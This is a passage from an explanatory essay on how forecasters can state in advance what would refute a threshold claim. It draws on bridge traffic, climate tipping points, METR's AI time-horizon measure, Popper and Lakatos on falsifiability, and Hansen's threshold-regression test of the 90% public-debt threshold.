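# Kill Conditions for Threshold Claims in Forecasting: How to Say in Advance What Would Refute Them

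## What does it mean to say that a timeline is bound by a threshold?

A threshold claim in forecasting ties the date of an event to when a growing quantity reaches a critical level, with little happening before that point and a great deal happening afterwards. For example, a traffic engineer might tell a town council that its river bridge will jam every weekday morning from 2030, because the bridge can handle any flow below 60 cars a minute and traffic is on trend to reach 60 that year. Forecasters make similar claims about when a geological fault will slip, when a government's creditors will lose confidence and when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform research.

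A threshold-bound thesis is a claim that an outcome's date is set by when a driver reaches a critical level. A kill condition is an observation that the claimant agrees in advance will count as refuting the thesis. Neither phrase is an established technical term.

The driver is the measurable quantity that is supposed to approach the threshold, here the number of cars crossing per minute. The threshold level, written θ, is the value of the driver at which things are supposed to change, here 60. The outcome is what should then happen, and it must be measured separately, for example by the number of cars that come to a standstill on a typical morning. If the engineer can only learn the bridge's capacity by waiting for a jam, the threshold is circular, because any year without a jam can be explained by saying that traffic has not reached capacity yet.

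The claim also needs a specific rival to be tested against. The rival is usually smooth change, in which stoppages grow along with traffic and no level of traffic is special. Suppose that traffic has reached 70 cars a minute and the cameras count 35 stopped cars. If that count had a probability of 1 in 20 under the engineer's thesis and 1 in 2 under the rival, the likelihood ratio (the probability under the thesis divided by the probability under the rival) is 0.1. The count is ten times as probable if stoppages grow smoothly. Without a rival, we couldn't calculate this ratio or tell how strongly the count weighs against the thesis.

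### Three readings of the same claim

"The bridge will jam in 2030, when traffic reaches 60 cars a minute" can mean three quite different things.

On the crossing reading, the date is the first t at which X(t) ≥ θ, where X(t) is the driver at time t and θ is a chosen level. Nothing else needs to happen on that date. The level might be a round number or a figure from a planning manual.

The response reading adds the claim that the outcome depends weakly on the driver below θ and strongly above it. The change can be a step, where the outcome jumps at θ, or a kink, where the outcome continues from the same value but climbs much faster.

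On the feedback reading, the outcome causes more of itself, and the process keeps going only past a critical value. Epidemics are the standard case. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 0.5, a single case from abroad leads on average to half a case in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on, for a total of 2 cases. For R below 1, the total is 1/(1 − R), or 10 cases when R is 0.9. At R = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 the outbreak grows until it begins to run out of people to infect or people change their behaviour. Traffic on a bridge could work the same way. When one driver brakes hard, the drivers behind have to brake too. On a quiet road the gaps between cars absorb the disturbance, but on a crowded one each stopped car stops more than one other.

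The table uses invented numbers. Traffic grows by ten cars a minute each year and reaches θ = 60 in year 4. The last four columns give the number of stopped cars on a typical morning under different assumptions.

| Year | Cars per minute | Has traffic reached 60? | Step | Kink | Feedback | Smooth rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | no | 4 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | no | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
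| 3 | 50 | no | 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 | yes | 80 | 6 | 11 | 30 |
| 5 | 70 | yes | 80 | 26 | 27 | 35 |
| 6 | 80 | yes | 80 | 46 | 68 | 40 |
| 7 | 90 | yes | 80 | 66 | 171 | 45 |

In the step, 4 cars stop below the threshold and 80 at or above it. In the kink, one car in ten stops in traffic up to 60, and each car beyond 60 adds two stopped cars. The feedback column starts each morning with one stopped car, and each stopped car then stops X/60 others on average, for ten rounds. In the smooth rival, half the cars stop.

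The crossing reading depends only on the third column, which is the same whichever of the others is true. The "yes" in year 4 can go with 80 stopped cars, or 6, or 11, or 30. So a forecaster who knows only that the driver will reach θ in 2030 knows almost nothing about the shape of what follows. Only the driver's value can refute a bare crossing claim. If the counters show 48 cars a minute in 2030, the claim was wrong, and if they show 60, it was right, even if nobody on the bridge notices any difference.

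To refute a step or a kink, someone has to measure the outcome on both sides of θ and find no break there. A step is easier to refute than a kink, because a single morning with 65 cars a minute and few stopped cars is strong evidence against a step. For a kink, the rule in the table gives 8 stopped cars at 61 cars a minute, which no one could tell from the 6 at the threshold, so the observer needs traffic well above 60 to distinguish the change of slope from day-to-day noise.

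Testing for feedback requires measuring the multiplier, the number of further stoppages that each stoppage sets off. The thesis fails if the multiplier stays below 1 when traffic is above 60. A quiet year 4 is no evidence against it, because a self-sustaining process takes time to become large. The feedback column has 11 stopped cars in the year of the crossing, compared with 80 in the step column. It also rises a little before the threshold, which a strict step does not. For the first five years it is nearly indistinguishable from the kink column (2, 3, 5, 11, 27 against 3, 4, 5, 6, 26), and the two differ clearly only in years 6 and 7.

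The choice of smooth rival matters just as much. The table uses a straight line, which looks nothing like the feedback column. Stoppages that double every year (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128) would have tracked that column closely without any threshold. "Smooth change" is therefore too vague to serve as a rival until somebody specifies the curve.

### The time horizon, a driver from AI forecasting

The driver that AI forecasters use most is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a professional 4 minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On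 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets it out, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to make do with an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success p against task length t:

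ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is larger for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, so the same system has a shorter horizon.

The result measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon describes success across tasks of a given length, and the chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Estimates also depend on the test conditions. In *How fast is autonomous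 AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. That estimate applies to AISI's set-up, with a fixed limit on how much text the model may process, and to tasks that resemble those in the test suite.

Forecasters like the measure because it has grown roughly exponentially, which makes crossing dates easy to compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, extrapolated the trend to a horizon of more than one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of h that doubles every d days reaches θ after d × log₂(θ/h) days. METR (2026) revised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, to 320 minutes, which is almost exactly five doublings short of 167 hours. Five doublings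 take 2.7 years at the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 (about 196 days), 1.8 years at the one since 2023 (131 days), and 1.2 years at the one since 2024 (89 days). A threshold twice as high would add only one more doubling. The date depends heavily on the growth rate and rather little on θ, so a forecaster can produce a precise-looking year while being vague about why one month is the level that matters.

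All of this is the crossing reading, since the formula includes no outcome. AISI fits the same kind of curve to its cyber results, and says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how the capabilities will carry over to real, defended systems.

The second of those gaps can be large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, tasks in real use were about 9 minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. The horizons he extrapolated from a general capability index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from that extrapolation, and METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work. Even so, anyone who forecasts that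 AI will take over research once the horizon passes a month has to measure the takeover separately, inside research organisations, because it cannot be inferred from the horizon.

The data behind the horizon do contain one real kink. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes people. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is one reason to interpret the scale carefully. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. An update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,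 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What a kill condition contains

A kill condition has five parts: an observation, the measure that produces it, a date, a judge and a verdict. For example, if the bridge engineer believes in a step, the engineer could sign this statement in 2027: "If the council's cameras count fewer than 50 stopped cars on the median weekday morning of March 2031, with traffic at 70 cars a minute or more, then the bridge has no step at 60. The county surveyor will decide whether the count was below 50." The step predicts 80 stopped cars and the smooth rival predicts 35, so 50 falls between them. An engineer who believed in a kink could not sign the same statement, because the kink predicts only 26 stopped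 cars at that level of traffic, and a count under 50 would fit that prediction.

The statement depends on conditions it does not test. The cameras have to work, and the council must not have closed a lane or opened another bridge downstream. These are auxiliary assumptions, which are assumptions about measurement or outside conditions that the test needs and that a disappointed claimant could blame for a failure. The engineer can easily list them in 2027, but any added in 2031, after a count of 33, will look like an excuse.

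The closest established idea to a kill condition is the "kill criteria" of Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* describes them as a list, made in advance, of signals for killing a project, cutting one's losses or changing one's mind. Duke's example is a poker player who leaves the table after losing $2,000. Notes on an interview with Duke from the podcast Coaching for Leaders add that the best criteria combine a state with a date. A kill condition also combines the two, but it is narrower because it always concerns a belief about the world. It also needs an outside judge, whereas a poker player can count the chips alone.

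It also differs from a probability forecast. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast that put the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 at a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15. Scoring rules can reward or punish that forecast, but no result refutes it. The forecaster had given a horizon of 12 hours a chance of less than one in five, and even good forecasters see results that unlikely about that often. The percentiles also don't specify which belief about the trend to give up after such a result. It was reasonable to revise the forecast a month later, but a kill condition would have fixed in advance what the forecaster would give up.

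The wording that settles a forecasting question comes closer. Forecasting sites publish rules for each question that cover what counts as a "yes", which source decides and by when. Those rules supply four of the five parts, all but the verdict. For example, a question might be "Will more than 30 cars stop on the median weekday morning of March 2031?", with traffic at 70 a minute. The engineer who believes in a step expects 80 and bets on yes. A councillor who expects things to get steadily worse, with no threshold, expects 35 and also bets on yes. If the question resolves yes, both win their bets, but a yes alone doesn't settle whether the bridge has a threshold.

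## How does a threshold claim become circular?

Suppose the bridge engineer drops the figure of 60 and tells the council only that the bridge will jam at some level of traffic. The threshold is now circular, and every quiet morning fits the claim, because the level may always be higher than any traffic so far.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) explained why claims of this kind are so safe from refutation. No observation can contradict "There are white ravens" if the statement has no limit of place or time, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, to make sure that there is no white one. A single white raven, however, refutes "All ravens are black."

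The engineer's new claim is that there is a level θ such that whenever X(t) ≥ θ, the bridge jams. A quiet morning at 95 cars a minute shows only that θ is above 95. A jam at 90 doesn't prove the claim either, because the bridge might run freely at 95 next month. One sighting would prove that white ravens exist, but no finite record of mornings can prove or refute the engineer's claim. The exception is a driver with a maximum value. If the driver is the share of households that own a car, and the outcome doesn't occur at 100%, there is no higher level left for θ.

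After a jam, the claim looks better supported than it is. A quantity that keeps growing without limit passes every level exactly once, so each date corresponds to one value of that quantity. If the bridge first jams in March 2033, when traffic is at 88 cars a minute, it is true that the bridge jammed when traffic reached 88. If the town library lent its 500,000th book that morning, it is equally true that the bridge jammed when the library reached 500,000 loans. Both statements only restate the date. To show that traffic matters and library loans do not, the engineer has to use the 88 to predict something new, such as when a similar bridge will jam.

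Popper used hafnium, element 72, to show how an existence claim can be made testable. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory, which gave them something definite to look for. A threshold claim similarly needs a number for θ, a fixed way of measuring the driver, a description of the outcome that doesn't mention θ, and a limit on the delay between the driver crossing θ and the outcome. The claim becomes circular when the claimant leaves one of these out or changes it after seeing the data.

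### Five circular forms

An ecologist says that lakes turn from clear to green when phosphorus reaches a critical concentration. One lake turned green at 38 micrograms per litre, so the ecologist puts its critical concentration at 38. Another is still clear at 55, so its critical concentration must be higher than 55. No lake can be a counterexample, because the ecologist has inferred each threshold from the outcome it is supposed to predict. To avoid this, the ecologist could estimate a common threshold from twenty lakes and test it on twenty others, or calculate each lake's threshold from its depth and the rate at which fresh water flows through it. If the estimate from the first group is 40 and lakes in the second turn green at anything from 10 to 200, the common threshold has failed. Both groups must include lakes that stayed clear, since a sample of only green lakes can't show how many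 others passed the same concentration without turning green.

A more familiar way to make a threshold claim circular is to move the threshold after a miss. An analyst warns that a country's lenders will desert it when public debt reaches 100% of national income. Debt reaches 100% and the lenders stay. The analyst now says 120%, and at 120% says 140%. The current debt never refutes the claim, because the analyst always sets the new level above it. AI forecasters have revised their thresholds too. Revision can be legitimate, since a better estimate of θ should replace a worse one, but the miss must count against the thesis. Suppose the analyst had said at the start that the level was equally likely to be 100%, 110%, 120% and so on up to 190%. Calm at 140% would then rule out five of the ten values. It had a probability of 0.5 under the analyst's thesis and 1 under a rival thesis that debt never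 frightens lenders, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Calm at 180% would lower the ratio to 0.1, and calm at 190% would lower it to zero. An analyst who then adds 200% to 290% has written a new thesis and should publish it as one, with the record of the old one attached.

A claimant can also keep the number and change what it measures. A retail consultant predicts that a town's high street will empty once online shops take 30% of what residents spend. They take 30%, and the high street is still busy. The consultant replies that electronics should never have been counted, because the high street hardly sold any, and that the online share without them is only 22%. Most such quantities have dozens of defensible measures, which grow at different speeds, so at any moment some are still below the threshold. To prevent this, the consultant can name the data series and the formula in advance. If the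 narrower measure really is better, the consultant can calculate what level it had reached in towns whose high streets have already emptied. That level may well not be 30%, which was estimated for a different measure.

The outcome is just as easy to adjust. A commentator says that house prices will crash once the average home costs eight times the average income. The ratio passes eight, prices fall by 6% and then recover, and the commentator says that this was a correction, not a crash. The commentator could also have counted the same 6% fall as the crash to claim success. Popper discusses an extreme version of this move in a footnote about lead. Suppose chemists make a melting point of about 335°C part of the definition of lead, as the philosopher Cornelius would have it. Then no piece of lead can ever melt at any other temperature, because a substance that did so would not be lead. Popper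 instead identifies lead by its atomic structure, so that a claim about its melting point could be wrong. The commentator can likewise define a crash without reference to the ratio or the theory, for example as a fall of at least 20% in the national price index within two years.

In the last form, the claimant keeps θ, the driver and the outcome fixed but keeps extending the time allowed between crossing θ and the outcome. Suppose a warden announces that the soil of a coastal marsh has passed the salt level at which the marsh must die. Ten years later the marsh is still green, and the warden replies that it will take longer to die. Because the warden set no deadline, no year's observations can contradict the claim. If a drought or a disease kills the marsh decades later, the warden will seem to have been right.

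Some delays are real, so forbidding them altogether would be a mistake. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the report of a workshop held by the World Climate Research Programme and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, lists a long gap between the point of no return and the full effect among the common traits of tipping systems. Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, add that a system may avoid tipping if it crosses a threshold only briefly, and may tip even if the outside pressure crosses no threshold. The warden can state the longest delay that the thesis allows, based on something like the lifespan of the plants, and name an earlier sign. If the warden predicts that no seedlings will survive within three years of the crossing, the council doesn't have to wait until 2070 to check the thesis.

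### The disputed definition of a tipping point

In climate science, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) defines a tipping point by an outcome that is hard to identify. A tipping point is a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The "and/or" allows the change to be abrupt, irreversible or both, and the "often" allows it to be neither. Because these qualifications exclude nothing, whether a change counts as tipping depends on "critical" and "reorganizes", which the definition doesn't explain.

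The looseness of the AR6 glossary definition does no harm until a forecaster uses "tipping point" to describe an outcome. Suppose someone predicts that a forest will pass a tipping point at 2°C of warming. At 2°C the forest thins slowly over a century, and it recovers when the climate cools. Under that definition, the forecaster can still claim to have been right.

Scientists do use "tipping point" this broadly. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, point out that ice sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on human timescales. Summer sea ice loss in the Arctic seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, because the ice area shrinks in proportion to the forcing (the outside pressure on the climate, such as greenhouse gases). Reviews of tipping points still often include it.

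Stricter definitions can be hard to test. The glossary of IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, attributes to the IPCC in 2019 a definition of *tipping point* under which the system "does not return to the initial state" even if the drivers abate. A system that did return would clearly fail this test. But Börner and Dijkstra note that nobody can check unless the forcing reverses, which for the climate could take a very long time. They also warn that even a linear system, which has no tipping points, can look irreversible if it responds slowly. *Global Tipping Points* (2023), a report on tipping points in nature and society, instead requires that change become self-perpetuating beyond a threshold, and treats abruptness and irreversibility as common but not required.

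Participants in a workshop in Paris in November 2025 called the AR6 definition "too vague and confusing" and proposed defining the tipping system instead of the tipping point. They defined a tipping element or system as a part of the Earth system whose changes, once it crosses a critical threshold, reinforce themselves and are "abrupt and/or not reversible on human timescales". This drops the word "often" from the AR6 definition, so a gradual and reversible change no longer counts. The change must also reinforce itself, which seems to rule out Arctic summer sea ice as Kopp and colleagues describe it. The participants asked for definitions of "irreversible" and "human timescales", and for a new definition of the tipping point itself. Without an agreed definition of a human timescale, which could be 30 years or 300, two forecasters could look at the same ice sheet and disagree about whether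 it had tipped. The wording is a recommendation for the next assessment, not an IPCC position.

Börner and Dijkstra, in a preprint of June 2026, drop abruptness and irreversibility altogether. They define a tipping event as a persistent nonlinear transition that a self-amplifying feedback drives, and they supply a test that can come out negative. The test begins with a null model, which is a specific smooth rival. The simplest one is

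m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

where F is the forcing, x is the predicted value of the quantity under study, x* is its value without any forcing, β is its sensitivity and m measures how sluggishly it responds. Researchers fit this model to the record and look at the gap between prediction and observation. To count as tipping, the system has to follow the model at first and then depart from it. The original model must go on failing for at least as long as the transition took, while a refitted version works again. Researchers must also trace the departure to a feedback that operates on the timescale of the transition.

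Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on simulations of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents. They fitted a version of the null model that can oscillate to a run with intermediate emissions, in which the circulation weakens and recovers. When they applied the same model to a run with high emissions, it underestimated the weakening by more than 5 million cubic metres of water a second, and the error persisted. They linked the difference to a known feedback involving salt and classed the second run as tipping.

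Their test has two limits that matter for forecasting. It works only after the new regime has lasted for a while, and its result depends on the choice of null model. In a second set of simulations, a null model with oscillations lasting decades misclassified the runs, while one with oscillations lasting centuries classified them correctly. A researcher who can pick the null model after seeing the result has much the same freedom as the retail consultant with the online sales figures.

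Defining the event more precisely does not establish the level at which it will happen, either. Kopp and colleagues cite a review that places the AMOC's threshold between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. If the circulation survived 3°C of warming, that would rule out only about a quarter of the range. In some climate models, the AMOC collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. If the real ocean behaves the same way, there is no single threshold, and the forecaster should give a probability of collapse for each amount of warming.

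### Blaming something other than the thesis

A claimant who fixes θ, the driver, the outcome and the delay in advance can still honestly defend the claim after a miss by blaming another assumption. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists can never test a hypothesis on its own. Newton's theory that light is a stream of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, this showed that at least one of Newton's assumptions was wrong, but not which one. The mistake could have been in his assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, for example.

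The same is true of the bridge. If the cameras count 33 stopped cars when traffic is at 70 cars a minute, then either there is no step at 60, or the cameras miscounted, or something downstream eased the traffic. How much the count should lower confidence in the step depends on how confident people were in the auxiliary assumptions beforehand. Suppose the council gives the step a probability of 0.5 and the auxiliary assumptions together a probability of 0.9, independently of each other, and that a low count is impossible if both hold and certain otherwise. The low count then had a probability of 0.55, including 0.05 for the case where the step exists but an auxiliary assumption failed. Seeing a low count therefore lowers the probability of the step from 50% to about 9%. If the council had given the auxiliary assumptions only 0.5, the probability of the step would fall to 33%. It is therefore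 better to check the cameras before the test, when nobody knows which side a fault would help.

Some philosophers have read Duhem as implying that a claimant can rescue any hypothesis by adjusting other assumptions. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this doesn't follow. The adjustments usually have consequences too. An engineer who says that the cameras miscount has to accept that they may also have miscounted on mornings that favoured the thesis, and anyone can check the count against the footage.

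Popper wanted a rule for deciding which adjustments to a theory to accept. He conceded that logic alone cannot prevent people from saving a theory by changing its definitions, adding assumptions or doubting the experimenter, so scientists have to decide not to do it. A changed definition produces a new theory, which they must test afresh. An added assumption is acceptable only if the theory then rules out more than it did before. Popper himself misapplied this rule. His example of a bad addition was Fitzgerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving bodies contract, which he said had no falsifiable consequences. In a later note he admitted that this was wrong, though he still considered the hypothesis less testable than special relativity.

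In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Imre Lakatos objected that Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. Physicists kept Newton's theory of gravitation even though it was common knowledge from the start that it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. They protected its central laws by adjusting auxiliary hypotheses, and sometimes proposed an unknown planet to explain an anomaly. Lakatos judged such adjustments by whether they led to new predictions. Halley, working with Newton's theory, predicted a comet's return decades ahead, and it came back after his death. Lakatos's example of bad adjustments was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrially developed society, and after it happened in Russia they devised an explanation that covered the known facts but predicted nothing new.

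This distinction applies to thresholds. Suppose an ecologist estimates a threshold of 40 micrograms from the first twenty lakes, then finds a lake that is clear at 55. The ecologist says that the lake's depth protects it. If the explanation ends there, it only saves the thesis. If the ecologist adds that every lake deeper than ten metres will stay clear up to 80 micrograms, the explanation becomes a prediction about lakes that nobody has sampled, and a small sample of them could prove it wrong.

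Lakatos would not have been enthusiastic about kill conditions. He said that a Newtonian, asked what experiment would make them abandon Newton's theory, might have been as baffled as a Marxist asked the same about Marxism. He thought a research programme could take decades to produce results, and that it was not dishonest to stay with one that was doing badly, as long as the record stayed public. He also held that there is no refutation without a better theory. These are good reasons not to stake a whole theory on one observation, but a kill condition can be much narrower. The engineer who loses the bet on a step at 60 gives up that step on that bridge, and can still believe the general theory of how braking spreads through traffic. Naming a rival in advance also partly meets Lakatos's demand for a better theory.

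### What untestability doesn't show

Falsifiability is a poor test of whether a claim is scientific or has any worth. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, shows that it sorts claims badly in both directions. Flat-earth theories are easy to falsify, since their maps make the distances between southern continents much too large. Dowsers' claim to find underground water with a stick was testable enough for the German government to fund a trial with 500 of them in 1986. By the same reasoning, publishing a kill condition doesn't in itself give anyone a reason to believe a forecast.

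Requiring falsifiability can also exclude respectable science. Modern cosmology assumes that the universe is roughly uniform on a sufficiently large scale. Astronomers still find irregularities on the largest scales they can probe, and if space is infinite, a defender can always say that the relevant scale is larger still. The assumption has the same form as the engineer's claim about some level of traffic. Norton doesn't think this makes cosmology a pseudoscience, and cosmologists need the assumption to derive their standard models of spacetime.

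Norton also recalls the philosopher Carl Hempel's awkward result that a claim can be falsifiable when its negation is not. A single jam would refute "this bridge never jams at any level of traffic", but no number of quiet mornings would refute its negation, "this bridge jams at some level of traffic". Anyone who always preferred the falsifiable claim would have to side with the first, although it is almost certainly false. We can know from the length of cars and their braking distance that every bridge has a limited capacity, without ever seeing this one jam.

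Norton thinks we should ask how much evidence supports a claim, and treats unfalsifiability as a warning sign that the evidence may be poor. Either no possible observation bears on the claim, or its defenders have been explaining away the observations that do. Strong evidence about cars and braking supports the engineer's vague claim, but it doesn't give a date. The year 2030 came from setting θ at 60, and an engineer who retreats to "some level" after a quiet 2030 has no basis for naming any year.

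## What data would tell a threshold from smooth change?

Suppose the bridge engineer does commit to 60 cars a minute, and the council has counts of stopped cars from several hundred mornings, some with less traffic than that and some with more. A statistician can then fit competing formulas to the counts and compare them. With x for the driver, y for the outcome and e for random noise, the formulas are:

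- Straight line: y = a + bx + e
- Kink at θ: y = a + b₁ min(x − θ, 0) + b₂ max(x − θ, 0) + e
- Step at θ: y = a + bx + dS + e, where S is 0 if x is below θ and 1 otherwise

In the kink, a is the outcome at θ, and b₁ and b₂ are the slopes below and above it. In the step, d is the size of the jump.

A straight line is a special case of a kink, with equal slopes, and of a step, with a jump of zero. A kink or a step therefore always fits the same data at least as well as the line, so a better fit is not in itself evidence of a threshold. The improvement has to be larger than chance would produce in data without one.

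The comparison also has to include a formula with no threshold. *Density‐Dependent Response of Alpine Meadows to Plateau Zokor Disturbance* examines how the digging of zokors, burrowing rodents of the Tibetan Plateau, affects grassland. It compares a step, a kink and a combination of the two. The kink and the combination fitted about equally well, and better than the step, so the paper averages their breakpoints to get a threshold of 166 new mounds per hectare. Since all three formulas contain a threshold, the comparison could show which kind fits best but not whether a line or a gentle curve would have fitted just as well.

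### Why a search always finds a threshold

If nobody knows θ in advance, the statistician has to search for it, usually by trying many candidate values. For each one, they fit the best kink or step at that value and add up the squared gaps between the formula and the data. The estimate of θ is the candidate with the smallest total. Some candidate always has the smallest total, so the search returns an estimate whether or not a threshold exists. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, remark that one of their search methods "always identifies a point".

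If stoppages on the bridge rise in a straight line with traffic, apart from noise from accidents, weather and school holidays, some mornings with unusually few stoppages will still cluster by chance at one level of traffic, and some with unusually many at another. The search for a threshold will put a kink or a step between them.

Curved data cause a different problem, which a larger sample doesn't cure. Suppose the number of stopped cars grows with the square of traffic, with no threshold. The council has evenly spaced, noise-free counts from 0 to 60 cars a minute. The best-fitting kink is at 30, and it removes 94% of the squared error left by a straight line. With counts from 0 to 100, the best kink moves to 50, because the estimate follows the middle of the data. It therefore helps to check whether an estimated threshold stays in place when observations cover a wider range, and whether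 a smooth curve fits as well as the kink.

Ordinary significance tests don't protect against thresholds found by chance. They measure how much an extra parameter improves the fit, then use a standard table to determine how often chance alone would improve it at least as much. The table is valid only if every parameter has a definite value when there is no threshold, and the threshold's location, θ, doesn't have one. If the slopes on both sides are equal, a kink at 40 and a kink at 70 give the same straight line. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, and *A sequential test procedure for the choice of the number of regimes* (2024) credits Davies (1987) and Watson and Engle (1985) with the first work on it.

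The search picks the most impressive of many results, but the table applies to a single test. Twenty unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Neighbouring candidates for θ are closely related, because a kink at 40 and a kink at 41 fit almost equally well. The true rate of false alarms is therefore between 5% and 64%, depending on the data.

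### Hansen's test and the 90% debt threshold

Threshold regression is a family of methods that estimate θ together with the relationship between driver and outcome on each side of it. In 1996 the economist Bruce Hansen gave it a test that allows for the search, by simulating how much improvement the search produces when there is no threshold. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, sets out the procedure for kinks:

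1. Fit a straight line and the best kink to the real data, and calculate T = n(v₀ − v₁)/v₁, where n is the number of observations, v₀ is the line's average squared error and v₁ is the kink's.
2. Make an artificial dataset without a threshold. Keep the real values of the driver, and replace each outcome with the line's error for that observation, multiplied by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
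3. Run the whole search again on the artificial data and calculate T for it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

Chance could produce a kink in the artificial datasets as easily as in the real one, so the comparison is fair. Statisticians have extended the idea to models with very many explanatory variables. The test in *Inference for High-Dimensional Regression with a Possible Threshold* (2024), for example, uses every candidate value of θ instead of only the selected one.

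Hansen tried the procedure on one of the best-known threshold claims in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff argued that growth slows markedly once public debt passes 90% of national income. They sorted annual data from 20 advanced economies since 1946 into four groups by level of debt. They reported average growth of 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of national income, and −0.1% when it was above 90%.

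In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin re-examined the spreadsheet behind these figures. A formula left out five of the countries, some available years were missing, and each country's average counted equally, however many years it covered. New Zealand's single year above 90%, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years of 2.4% growth. With the missing data restored and each year weighted equally, growth above 90% averaged 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their other choices.

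The corrected average growth rates were 4.2% when debt was below 30% of GDP, 3.1% between 30% and 60%, 3.2% between 60% and 90%, and 2.2% above 90%. The fall at 90% is no larger than the fall at 30%, where Reinhart and Rogoff had claimed no threshold. Group averages can't distinguish a threshold from smooth change, because a gradual decline in growth as debt rises would also give the lowest average in the group with the most debt.

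Hansen used American data for 1792 to 2009 and related each year's growth to the previous year's debt ratio and growth. He searched debt levels from 10% to 70% in steps of 0.1 and found the best-fitting kink at 43.8%. Below it, growth rose slightly with debt, and above it growth fell by about 0.07 percentage points for each extra point of debt. The test statistic T was 5.66. If somebody had named 43.8% before seeing the data, the standard table would have given a p-value of about 0.02, which most economists would accept as evidence of a kink. Hansen's simulation, which allows for the search, gave a p-value of 0.15.

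Hansen called the result inconclusive. In his simulations, the test detected a kink as large as the estimated one only about 70% of the time, so a p-value of 0.15 is also weak evidence against the thesis. The 90% confidence interval for the threshold ran from 31% to 70%, the highest level he tried. Debt reached 80% of national income in only seven of the 218 years, so the American record contains very little information about a threshold at 90%.

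A driver with a strong trend, such as debt, creates two further difficulties. *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable* (2026) shows that some threshold effects are large enough to detect but too small to locate, so more data would confirm that a threshold exists without showing its level. The paper's test also requires the noise in the outcome to be independent of the driver's entire path, past and future. Public debt probably breaks this condition, since a recession shrinks national income and so raises the debt ratio in the following years. Hansen's simulations hold the debt series fixed, so they leave this effect out.

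Economists have since disagreed about the shape as well. A reanalysis of the same American series rejected the assumption that growth is continuous at the threshold and fitted a jump. Bentour (2018), in *On the public debt and growth threshold*, applied Hansen's kink model to 20 advanced economies from 1880 to 2010 and concluded, in the words of the subtitle, that "one size does not necessarily fit all". This makes it risky for a forecaster to take a 90% threshold from an international average and apply it to one country.

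### Finding θ in one sample and testing it in another

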